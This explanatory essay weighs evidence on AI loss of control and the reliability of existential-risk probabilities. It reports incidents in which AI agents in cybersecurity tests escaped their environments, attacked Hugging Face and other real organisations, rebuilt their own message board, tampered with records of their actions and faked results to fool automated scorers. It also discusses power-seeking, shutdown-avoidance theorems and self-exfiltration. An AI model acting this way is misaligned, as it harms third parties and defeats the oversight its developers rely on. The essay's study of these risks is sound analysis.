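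The story deserves some suspicion because AI companies benefit when their products look powerful. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that some commentators wondered whether this incident and a similar one at Anthropic were publicity stunts. But Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI had traced it, outsiders studied about 1,300 transcripts, and the details are embarrassing for OpenAI. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several signs that its models were escaping from their test environments. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet.

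### Incidents at Anthropic and the UK's testing institute

The news from OpenAI prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own tests. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude might have been able to reach the internet. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The instructions in each case described a simulated exercise with no internet connection, but a fault in the outside contractors' test environments left the models connected.

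These cases are much weaker evidence of an unintended aim than the Hugging Face attack, because a human security tester with the same instructions might well have done the same thing. But they show that an AI system can cause real trouble when people are mistaken about what it is connected to.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident of its own in the last week of July. It ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with several models, and in ten runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet (AISI, 2026). AISI counted 19 such actions. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Schneier (2026) quotes AISI's breakdown, which attributes 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He calls this kind of action "genie behavior",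 presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted.

AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose, switched off some of their safeguards, and not explicitly told them what was off limits. That makes the result less surprising, although few people would need to be told not to attack strangers. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI saw signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" and had not anticipated anything so severe. According to a passage from AISI's technical paper, reproduced in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), all the attempts failed and AISI knew of no real harm. AISI discovered the incident three days after it began on 25 July and contained it within about an hour.

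None of these numbers measures how often AI misbehaves in ordinary use. Unsanctioned action occurred in about 8% of AISI's runs and about 0.004% of the runs Anthropic reviewed, but the tests and safeguards differed. OpenAI later built a test of whether a model would break into computer infrastructure during such an exercise, and found that the tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. This is reassuring for users of ChatGPT, but less so for the models that companies run internally without those protections, where the problems began.

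People have now observed AI systems acting outside their authority in the real world, not only in simulations. All three cases arose in cybersecurity tests, which encourage a model to attack things, and at least two involved weakened safeguards. A sceptic can reasonably call such tests unusual, but nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and many of them recognised that they shouldn't.

### AI that speeds up AI research

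El Louadi says that no system has ever shown sustained, autonomous self-improvement, and he supports this with two graphs. The first shows error falling smoothly as companies use more computing power, without the sudden break that a self-improving AI would cause. The plotted errors are expected values that he calculated from the growth in computing power with a known formula, not measurements. Steady growth put through a smooth formula gives a smooth line, so the graph could not have shown a break even if one had occurred.

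The second graph compares spending with results. Annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion by 2025, while the yearly gain on a multiple-choice exam called MMLU fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 points in 2025. He reads this as diminishing returns, but the gains had to shrink because the maximum score is 100% and the best models were already close to 90% by 2024.

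His better argument, which doesn't depend on the graphs, is that people came up with all the main advances of 2023 to 2025 and chose the goals and the data. A model that helps a researcher write code faster is far less capable than one that could redesign itself without help.

He attacks a stronger claim than the one in the chain, which is only that AI speeds up AI research. There is some evidence for that. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they warrant some caution. The company's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports its tests of that model, found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

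These two findings are compatible. Suppose Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before. The job would take 74% of the original time, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. That is a useful gain but far short of a doubling. The real gain is probably smaller, because supervising Claude takes time and the work it leads may not be what was slowing the researchers down.

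There is some evidence for this claim. At least one company reports that AI does a growing share of the work there, but nobody has shown the runaway process that Good described. Bengio and colleagues thought progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or, if AI began to speed up AI research, accelerate dramatically. El Louadi concedes that data up to 2025 can't rule out a later acceleration.

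### Thorstad's objection to the power-seeking argument

Nobody has observed a lasting loss of control, so that part of the case depends on argument. The main argument starts with the premise that some things are useful for almost any goal. An AI can't finish its task if it stops running, so it has a reason to keep running whatever the task is, and more money or computing power would usually help too. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. According to this argument, a very capable AI with the wrong goal would try to gain power and to stop people from correcting it, and it would succeed.

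Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this reasoning establishes much less than its defenders think. The claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would actually pursue power is stronger than the claim that power would help agents achieve many different goals. A much stronger claim, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that they would pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

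Defenders usually reply that an AI's goals will be misaligned, but misalignment can be harmless, as in an AI that cares slightly too much about whether people drink green tea. Thorstad wants a reason to expect misalignment so extreme that an AI would barely mind disempowering humanity, or would want something else enough to do it anyway. He doesn't think the agent with the bucket on its head provides one, because it was a very simple system and language models understand far more about what people want. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. Its answer was no, and it gave sensible moral reasons.

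Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI would seek power. The best-known attempt is by Alexander Turner and colleagues, from 2021. They imagine an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. They define the power of a state *s* as:

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

V\* is the total reward that the agent could collect from *s* onwards if it always chose the best action. R(*s*) is the reward in *s*, which the formula subtracts because power concerns only the rewards that the agent can still get. E is an average over the different rewards that the agent might have. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones, and the fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit. A state therefore gives an agent power if the agent could do well from there whatever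 its goal.

Suppose the agent can either shut down, a single state it can never leave, or enter a room with several states to move between. Turner and colleagues proved that, of all the ways to shuffle the rewards among the states, at least as many favour the room as favour shutting down. This is because the highest reward is more likely to land somewhere in the room than on the one state outside it. They concluded that most such agents would avoid being turned off, and conjectured that they would also gather resources at the expense of everyone else.

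One of Thorstad's three objections is that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, which an agent could do without wanting to disempower anyone. An agent whose goal is to save the whales, for example, could avoid shutdown or put itself in a better position to reach that goal without any such desire.

He also thinks the danger in the theorem would be suspiciously easy to remove. Designers could replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent does nothing but count sheep. By the same mathematics, most agents would go to Dreamland and stay there. This may seem absurd, because a clever agent would see that Dreamland amounts to being turned off. If so, counting states is a poor way to predict what a clever agent will do.

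His last objection is that nobody gets their values by shuffling. Upbringing shapes a person's values, as training shapes an AI's. So a decent person isn't decent only by luck, even though most shuffles of their values would favour harming an old lady in some way. Most would do so because there are many more ways to harm her than to help her across the street.

### The best reply to Thorstad

The best reply accepts that training matters and examines its effects. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár extended Turner's approach to trained agents. They considered only the goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training, and showed that, under some simplifying assumptions, an agent facing a new choice about shutting down would probably still avoid shutdown. Thorstad thinks many of his criticisms also apply to later theorems of this kind, and the result's relevance depends on whether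 its assumptions hold for real systems.

The events of July 2026 are more persuasive. Thorstad's evidence from GPT-4o is about what a model says when asked an ethical question. The agents at OpenAI also gave the right answer in their own reasoning, but hundreds of them then attacked Hugging Face. Understanding morality evidently isn't enough to make a model act on it. And if OpenAI is right that its training reinforced cheating, a developer can accidentally push a model towards bad behaviour without any random shuffling.

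A defender can also say that Thorstad sets the bar too high. In the version of the argument that he quotes, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith claims that *some* misaligned systems will seek power over people, not that a wide range of intelligent agents would. One sufficiently capable system that seeks power might be enough, even if most others would not.

This reply seriously weakens the case for Thorstad's optimism about language models, but it doesn't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped thinking about their own tasks and begun to collect access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale. But the agents were collecting these to pass a test, and nothing in their reasoning, as OpenAI and the outside investigators describe it, suggests that they would have disempowered humanity to do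 so. Thorstad never claimed to prove that AI is safe, only that the leading arguments for catastrophe fall short, and he still seems to be right about those arguments.

### Whether the incidents are evidence of a coming loss of control

Bengio and colleagues say that a loss of control would happen only if AI systems were able to undermine human control, had a tendency to do so, and were deployed somewhere that gave them the opportunity. The opportunity depends on how important the connected systems are, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do.

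In February 2026 they judged that AI systems did not yet have the necessary capabilities. Agents consistently failed on longer tasks and lost track of what they had done. In one laboratory study, a model copied what it took to be its own code and weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) to a new server. But models could not reliably complete other steps needed to spread on their own, such as passing the identity checks for renting computing power. An AI would also have to combine many such abilities over a long time in the real world, which no system they reviewed could do.

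Some of that assessment now looks out of date. The agents in July kept up a complicated project for days, and new agents took over work from earlier ones. When OpenAI rebuilt the system the agents used to communicate, which wiped their messages, the agents had a new message board running within about a day. They also worked on tampering with the records of their own actions. In a shorter post about the same investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that more than 7% of the transcripts contained a faked result, in which an agent appeared to run one command while it ran another. All of these were small tests and easy to notice. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, but the same techniques could be used to deceive people.

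Other details fit the theory less well. According to the standard argument, an agent will protect itself, but in July some agents deliberately risked or ended their own runs to gain information for the others. A defender of the theory can say that these agents were serving a shared goal, and that a group which sacrifices its members may be harder to stop than a selfish individual. That could be true, but most people wouldn't have predicted such sacrifices from the standard argument.

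The attack on Hugging Face also faded because many of the agents, including all of the main coordinators that the investigators identified, had reached the end of their runs by the morning of 12 July, and the remaining agents had found little that helped them. OpenAI and AISI were each able to stop what was happening once they discovered it, so neither incident was a loss of control, even on a small scale. OpenAI calls its own case a "warning shot" and says that its monitoring software would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on those tests.

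The incidents are therefore direct evidence that AI systems pursue unintended aims and act outside their authority, but only indirect evidence for a lasting loss of control. They weaken two common reasons for doubting that risk: that a model which knows right from wrong will behave well, and that agents can't keep up a long project. The strongest reason for doubt remains, which is that no agent has yet tried to take lasting control from people. A lasting loss of control is still an inference, but it is now based on real events as well as thought experiments.

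How much can be inferred depends partly on what the agents would have done with more time or a different goal. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine whether agents in such incidents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR expects a full investigation of a single incident could take weeks or months.

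## Whether the risk can be given a probability

There are no past AGIs from which to calculate the risk, but people still publish estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, thinks it is effectively zero. Whether a government should act on any of these estimates depends on how they were made.

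### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921. In his terms, people face a risk when they know the odds. One of his examples was a champagne maker whose bottles sometimes burst. The maker doesn't know which bottles will burst but knows roughly what share will, and can treat the breakages as an ordinary cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to build a bigger factory faces uncertainty, because the decision is too unusual for anyone to use similar cases to calculate the odds of finding enough customers.

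Deep uncertainty is when people can't agree on the possible outcomes, on a model of how actions lead to them, or on their probabilities. A government that buries nuclear waste, for example, may have to consider the next 100,000 years. Engineers can estimate how fast the containers will corrode, but there is no agreed model of who will live above the site or whether they will dig.

Many economists and statisticians reject Knight's distinction. They point out that a person who has to choose between bets will reveal the probability they assign to any event, including the success of the factory. But that probability measures the person's confidence, and two people who know the same facts may assign very different probabilities.

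The uncertainty about AGI looks deep, because experts disagree about how advanced AI would behave as well as about the odds of harm. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group thinks of AI as a tool without goals of its own, which its owners can always switch off, while the other expects advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Only about 10% of the people he contacted replied, so the clusters may not be typical of AI experts in general. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with ideas such as instrumental convergence. Field concludes that AI safety researchers should explain these ideas better, but some respondents may be unfamiliar with them because they found them unconvincing and read no further.

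### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

The best-known case against using these numbers is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024). They argue that in a liberal democracy, the state should not limit people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". So if a government wants to stop companies from releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify, it has to explain to the people who would lose out why the danger justifies their loss. If its explanation relies on a probability, it has to explain the probability too. They don't object to academics making such forecasts or companies using them privately.

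Narayanan and Kapoor then consider how a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. One way is to use past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of a group of similar drivers, which statisticians call a reference class. A different choice of class might change the estimate by 20% or so, which an insurer can tolerate. Political events are harder to estimate this way. When people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, no country had done so, but forecasters could at least look at other failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. People have tried to estimate the risk of extinction from AI using extinct animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is evidence about whether someone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

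Another way is to deduce the probability from a theory, as scientists can for asteroids. They can estimate how often large impacts happen from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and they can use data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computation AGI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain. That assumption is much shakier than anything in the asteroid model, and the estimates don't address loss of control.

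That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". A guess can be worth trusting if the guesser has often been right before. But someone who is good at predicting elections has no special authority on whether aliens will land next year, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the same is true of whether AI will cause extinction.

They also suspect that most guesses are too high, because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They concede that forecasters might guess too low for other reasons, but they set those reasons aside because the people who want restrictions cite the high estimates and so have to defend them.

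The objections about past cases and theory are convincing for the catastrophe as a whole but less so for the earlier steps towards it. Researchers can now count how often agents do something unauthorised in a particular test, as the UK's AI Security Institute did after its cybersecurity exercise. These counts could help estimate the chance of another incident under similar conditions, but they don't measure how likely such incidents are to lead to a lasting loss of control, which any estimate of the total risk has to include.

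### The 2022 tournament

The most careful attempt to collect these judgements was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future) and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other dangers.

Participants made forecasts alone and then in teams, and had to write down their reasons. The organisers gave prizes for good explanations. Nobody could check forecasts for 2050 or 2100 in time to reward accuracy, so for those questions the organisers rewarded those who correctly predicted what the others would say.

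Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Any fall in the population to below 5,000 counted as extinction. For a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% for experts and 2.13% for superforecasters.

Estimates also varied widely within each group. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12% or more, and another quarter at 0.25% or less. They read the participants' explanations and found the kind of speculation anyone might come up with. One idea was that AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold.

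Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They say this would be puzzling if the participants had been patiently weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking for confirmation of what they already thought. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, when someone could have proved them wrong. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

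The experts may also have been an unusual group. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that about 42% of all the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that takes extinction risks very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out before the end.

The same discussion mentions a separate survey of the public, in which estimates of the chance of extinction were about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds ("1 in so many") instead of a percentage. One of the institute's staff replied that the size of the effect had surprised them, but that it was probably smaller among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to thinking about probabilities. That is plausible, but even a far smaller effect could account for the tenfold gap between the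 experts' and superforecasters' estimates.

### Later surveys

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the latest results were published in September 2026, but the responses date from December 2024, long before the attack on Hugging Face. The median researcher gave a 10% chance, up from 5% in 2023, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was 18.3%, and about a quarter of respondents gave 25% or more.

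AI Impacts sent its survey to nearly 20,000 people who had published in leading venues, and about 10% answered. Researchers at the companies that build frontier models were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. Five and ten percent are both convenient round numbers, so the median could double because of a fairly small change of mood.

The survey's results show how much forecasts can depend on wording. The researchers' median date for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042. When they were asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the median was 2098, although the two events sound almost the same.

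In June 2026, MIT researchers published a study in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, reading one another's reasons as they went. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the experts judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. These figures are less alarming than they sound next to the tournament's, because the study counted losses of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, and a single severe hurricane can cost that much.

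Individual scientists still give estimates. In September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that month that a 10% chance within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". He said in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

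These surveys covered different people and different events, so they can't show whether the risk rose between 2022 and 2026. They do show that many well-informed people consider the risk far from negligible, and someone who thinks it is close to zero should be able to explain what those people have got wrong.

### How many forecasts it takes to expose a bad forecaster

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that even if some forecasters were reliably better than others, nobody could identify them, so governments would not know whom to listen to. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and always reports it. Forecaster G knows it too but never reports less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. The true probabilities of the events they forecast are evenly distributed between 0 and 1. F is the better forecaster, and Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts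 each would have to make before there was a 95% chance that F had the better score.

How well a probability forecast does depends on how it is scored. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened.

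Let ε be G's minimum forecast, 0.01. F and G give different forecasts only when the true probability is below ε, which happens for a fraction ε of the events. On those events, F's average advantage is roughly ε by the log score and ε² by the Brier score, which squares the small difference between the forecasts. Averaged over all events, the advantage is therefore roughly ε² (0.0001) by the log score and ε³ (0.000001) by the Brier score.

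Luck has a much larger effect. Even a perfect forecaster scores badly when something unlikely happens, and Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1. After N forecasts, luck shifts a forecaster's average score by about √(0.1/N). That shift has to be much smaller than F's advantage before anyone can be confident that F is better, so N has to be around 1/ε⁴ for the log score, or about a hundred million forecasts, and around 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score, or about a trillion. One of the largest forecasting projects ever run collected just over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers, according to *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*.

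But F and G are forecasting different events in this example, so luck affects each one's results separately. If they forecast the same events, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough. A test that used only rare events would need far fewer. Suppose F and G each answered 1,000 questions about events whose true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1%. About five of the events would happen, but G's forecasts would imply ten, and luck would rarely explain a gap that large.

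Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong to say that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating rare events. They still have a good point about AI, because someone who has accurately forecast a thousand rare floods and bank failures might be very bad at predicting what a superintelligence would do.

The evidence so far supports them on this. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found no correlation between participants' accuracy on those questions and their views on existential risk.

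Both groups underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This may undermine one of the superforecasters' reasons for giving such a low probability of extinction, though it doesn't prove them wrong. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters who replied raised their median from 0.225% to 1% when told to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. If they now think AGI is more likely to arrive by then, they should probably raise their estimate of the risk.

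### Arguments for using numbers anyway

Defenders of forecasting reply that everyone who discusses the risk is making a prediction, with or without a number. Words such as "negligible" and "unlikely" mean different things to different people, and a number at least shows where two people disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves used a number to disagree with Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. They said this was about a thousand times more than they would call optimistic, which implies a figure of about 0.015%. If Khan had only called herself an optimist, nobody could have seen how much they disagreed.

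Stating probabilities also lets people see how new evidence changes opinions. In December 2021 the forecasting website Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The combined forecast was 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February, while some news outlets were still confidently predicting that Russia wouldn't invade. It invaded on 24 February. This is a fair example of a useful forecast about an unusual event, though forecasters could draw on many earlier wars and learned the outcome within weeks.

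*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI to the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. Like AI forecasters, the engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on. Officials who manage risks often have to decide with only rough and disputed estimates, because doing nothing is also a decision. The comparison is helpful, but the engineers had better evidence than AI forecasters do, since they had seen damaged seals on earlier flights and nobody has seen AI come close to causing extinction.

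A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised the simpler objection that if nobody can defend an estimate of 10%, nobody can defend 0.01% either. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, which is a prediction about the same unprecedented events. They promise to argue for it in a later essay. Their view about who bears the burden of proof is a reasonable political principle, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

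### When an argument for safety might be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a more precise reason to distrust very low estimates. An expert who calculates that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance has really calculated the chance if the expert's argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

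P(X|A) is the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the probability if it isn't. Suppose an expert's argument puts the risk at one in a billion, but the argument has a 0.1% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is flawed. The case where the argument is sound adds about one in a billion to the total probability. The case where it is flawed adds 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. The total is therefore about one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the expert's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the expert has made a mistake.

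A 0.1% chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones. Physicists make mistakes too, even when the stakes are high. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT. It released 15 megatons because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

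Researchers can reduce the problem by finding independent arguments for the same conclusion. Physicists did this when people worried that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole. They argued that any black hole would quickly evaporate. Even if it didn't, it would be unable to lose its electric charge, and similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. If it could lose its charge, either it would grow too slowly to matter, or similar black holes would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. All of these arguments would have to fail for the collider to be dangerous.

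*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to courts. One of the physicists who wrote the collider's safety analysis spoke of probabilities below one in 10⁴⁰. A judge who hears a number like that should ask how likely it is that the physicist has overlooked something.

In the debate about AI, the formula mainly counts against people who are certain. The tournament's superforecasters gave a one-in-a-million chance of extinction caused by AI by 2030. If that figure came from an argument with a 0.1% chance of being flawed, and the risk were 1% if it was, the true figure would be about ten times higher. (They may already have allowed for their own mistakes, in which case the correction would count them twice.)

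The formula also counts against certainty of doom. Suppose an argument makes catastrophe 99% likely if it is sound, but has a 40% chance of being flawed, in which case the risk is 5%. The overall probability is then about 61%. Thorstad's objections to the power-seeking argument suggest that 40% might be too low for that argument.

It doesn't give a reliable figure for AI, though. Ord and colleagues admit that P(X|not A) is the hardest part to estimate, because people have to judge how dangerous the world is if their best account of it is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that no model can calculate the probability that it is itself mistaken, so a forecaster who allows for that possibility has to guess.

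### Decisions that need a number

Governments need a number when they have set a limit on acceptable risk. Ord and colleagues work through an example for the Large Hadron Collider. If the limit were 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, its probability would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody could defend such a low figure without further argument. A regulator that set a similar limit for AGI would have the same problem, since none of the surveys gives a figure nearly that precise.

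Governments may also need a number to decide whether an expensive restriction is worthwhile. Suppose officials treat an AI catastrophe as a loss of $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output. A testing programme that costs $1 billion and removes a tenth of the risk is worth its cost if the probability of the catastrophe is above 0.01%. The tournament's experts, at 3%, and its superforecasters, at 0.38%, would both support it. A temporary ban that costs $1 trillion and removes half of the risk is worth its cost only if the probability is above 2%, so the experts would support it and the superforecasters would not.

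To do this calculation, officials would also need to know how much each measure reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. If a ban increased the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, no estimate of the risk's probability would justify the ban. If officials counted extinction as an infinite loss, because of all the people who would never be born, almost any measure that reduced the risk would seem justified. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs anything they give up in this life.

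Deciding what to do next often requires less agreement than settling the probability. Hadshar reports that when the tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among extinction risks, superforecasters and experts both gave the largest share to AI, although their estimates of the danger differed about tenfold. When the organisers asked them to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything, the superforecasters' final answers gave the most to preventing nuclear war, while the experts still put AI first. A government could therefore agree to spend a little more on AI safety without settling the probability, but it could not decide its whole budget for preventing catastrophes that way.

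Some decisions don't need a probability. A legislature can require companies to test their models and report serious incidents, because these duties help reveal how large the risk is and cost relatively little if the risk turns out to be small. The study in the Diablo Canyon case didn't depend on a probability either.

A government can sometimes justify even a costly restriction without a probability. The European ban in the Pfizer case rested on evidence about how the drug could cause harm. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's inference that restrictions are unjustified because the probabilities are unreliable, since a state can give its citizens other reasons. But banning one farm drug is a far smaller imposition than stopping the development of AI. To justify stopping it without a defensible probability, a government would need much stronger evidence than anyone has yet produced about how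 a lasting loss of control could happen.

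## What cannot be predicted about AGI

What an AGI will do, what form it will take and when it will arrive are three separate questions, and people can know little about one and a lot about another. Seismologists can't say when the next big earthquake will strike San Francisco, for example, but engineers know fairly well what it will do to a brick building. People who argue that rules for AGI must stay broad because nobody can tell what it will be like are treating the three questions as one.

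### The chess argument

A well-known argument that people can't predict what a very capable machine will do comes from chess. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that Deep Blue's programmers could not have told it what to play in every position. There are far too many positions, and the programmers were much weaker players than Kasparov, so a machine limited to moves they thought were good would have lost to him. They had to let it search for its own moves, so they could not predict what it would play.

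Anyone who could have predicted every move that Deep Blue would make against Kasparov could have played those moves and won. So anyone who can predict all of the machine's moves can play at least as well as it does, and a weaker player can't predict them all.

The programmers could still predict that Deep Blue's moves would tend to lead to winning positions. In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster. A weak player guessing the next move can only look for the best move on the board, so the guess is the same whichever grandmaster is about to play. The weak player can still expect Kasparov to win.

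The chess argument is less reassuring when applied to AGI. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written it into the program, while developers today train their systems and sometimes get aims they didn't intend. If nobody knows a machine's aim, its skill doesn't help anyone predict the result. If its aim conflicts with what people want, the same argument implies that people will lose.

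### Yampolskiy's general version

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, extends the argument from chess to every kind of decision. He claims that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a smarter-than-human system will do to reach its goals, even if they know the goals. His proof is short:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. Then the person could make the same decisions.
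3. So the person would be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The step from 2 to 3 is doubtful. A weak chess player could have predicted Deep Blue's moves by running a second copy with the same positions and settings, and would still have been a weak player. Developers can likewise run a copy of a model and watch what it does. The copy may take as long as the original, and nobody can reproduce everything that a system will encounter in the outside world, but these practical limits don't follow from the definition of superintelligence.

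The proof also shows only that people can't predict every decision. They might still predict most of them, just as a beginner can often see that Deep Blue is about to recapture a piece. Yampolskiy concedes that statistical predictions can do better than chance and that people can usually predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the steps in between. He concludes that AI can never be 100% safe, but that developers can make it safer because they can predict some things about it.

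He also cites Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computer science which shows that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program will show some particular behaviour. People can still prove things about individual programs. In 2009, for example, Australian researchers proved that seL4, the small core of an operating system, meets its specification. Nobody can do this for a large language model. Bengio and colleagues say that computer scientists can't yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

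The software around a model can be much simpler than the model, though. An engineer can determine whether a system can send email by checking whether it has any route to a mail server, without predicting what it would write.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky doubt that such checks are enough for a machine that acts in many areas of life. They think engineers will have to verify what the system is trying to do, because nobody can list every situation it will meet. They admit that this is awkward, and compare the engineers to an aircraft designer who promises that a plane is very safe without knowing whether it will flap its wings or fill itself with helium.

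So engineers can check a limit without predicting each act, but only if they have thought of the ways around it. A computer network has many such ways, unlike a chessboard, which has very few. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 got past two limits that OpenAI had meant to impose.

### Smooth curves and sudden abilities

Some things about future models are easy to predict. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls along a smooth curve as computing power, data and model size increase. According to Bengio and colleagues, these "scaling laws" have held while models grew about a millionfold, although nobody has proved that they must continue to hold.

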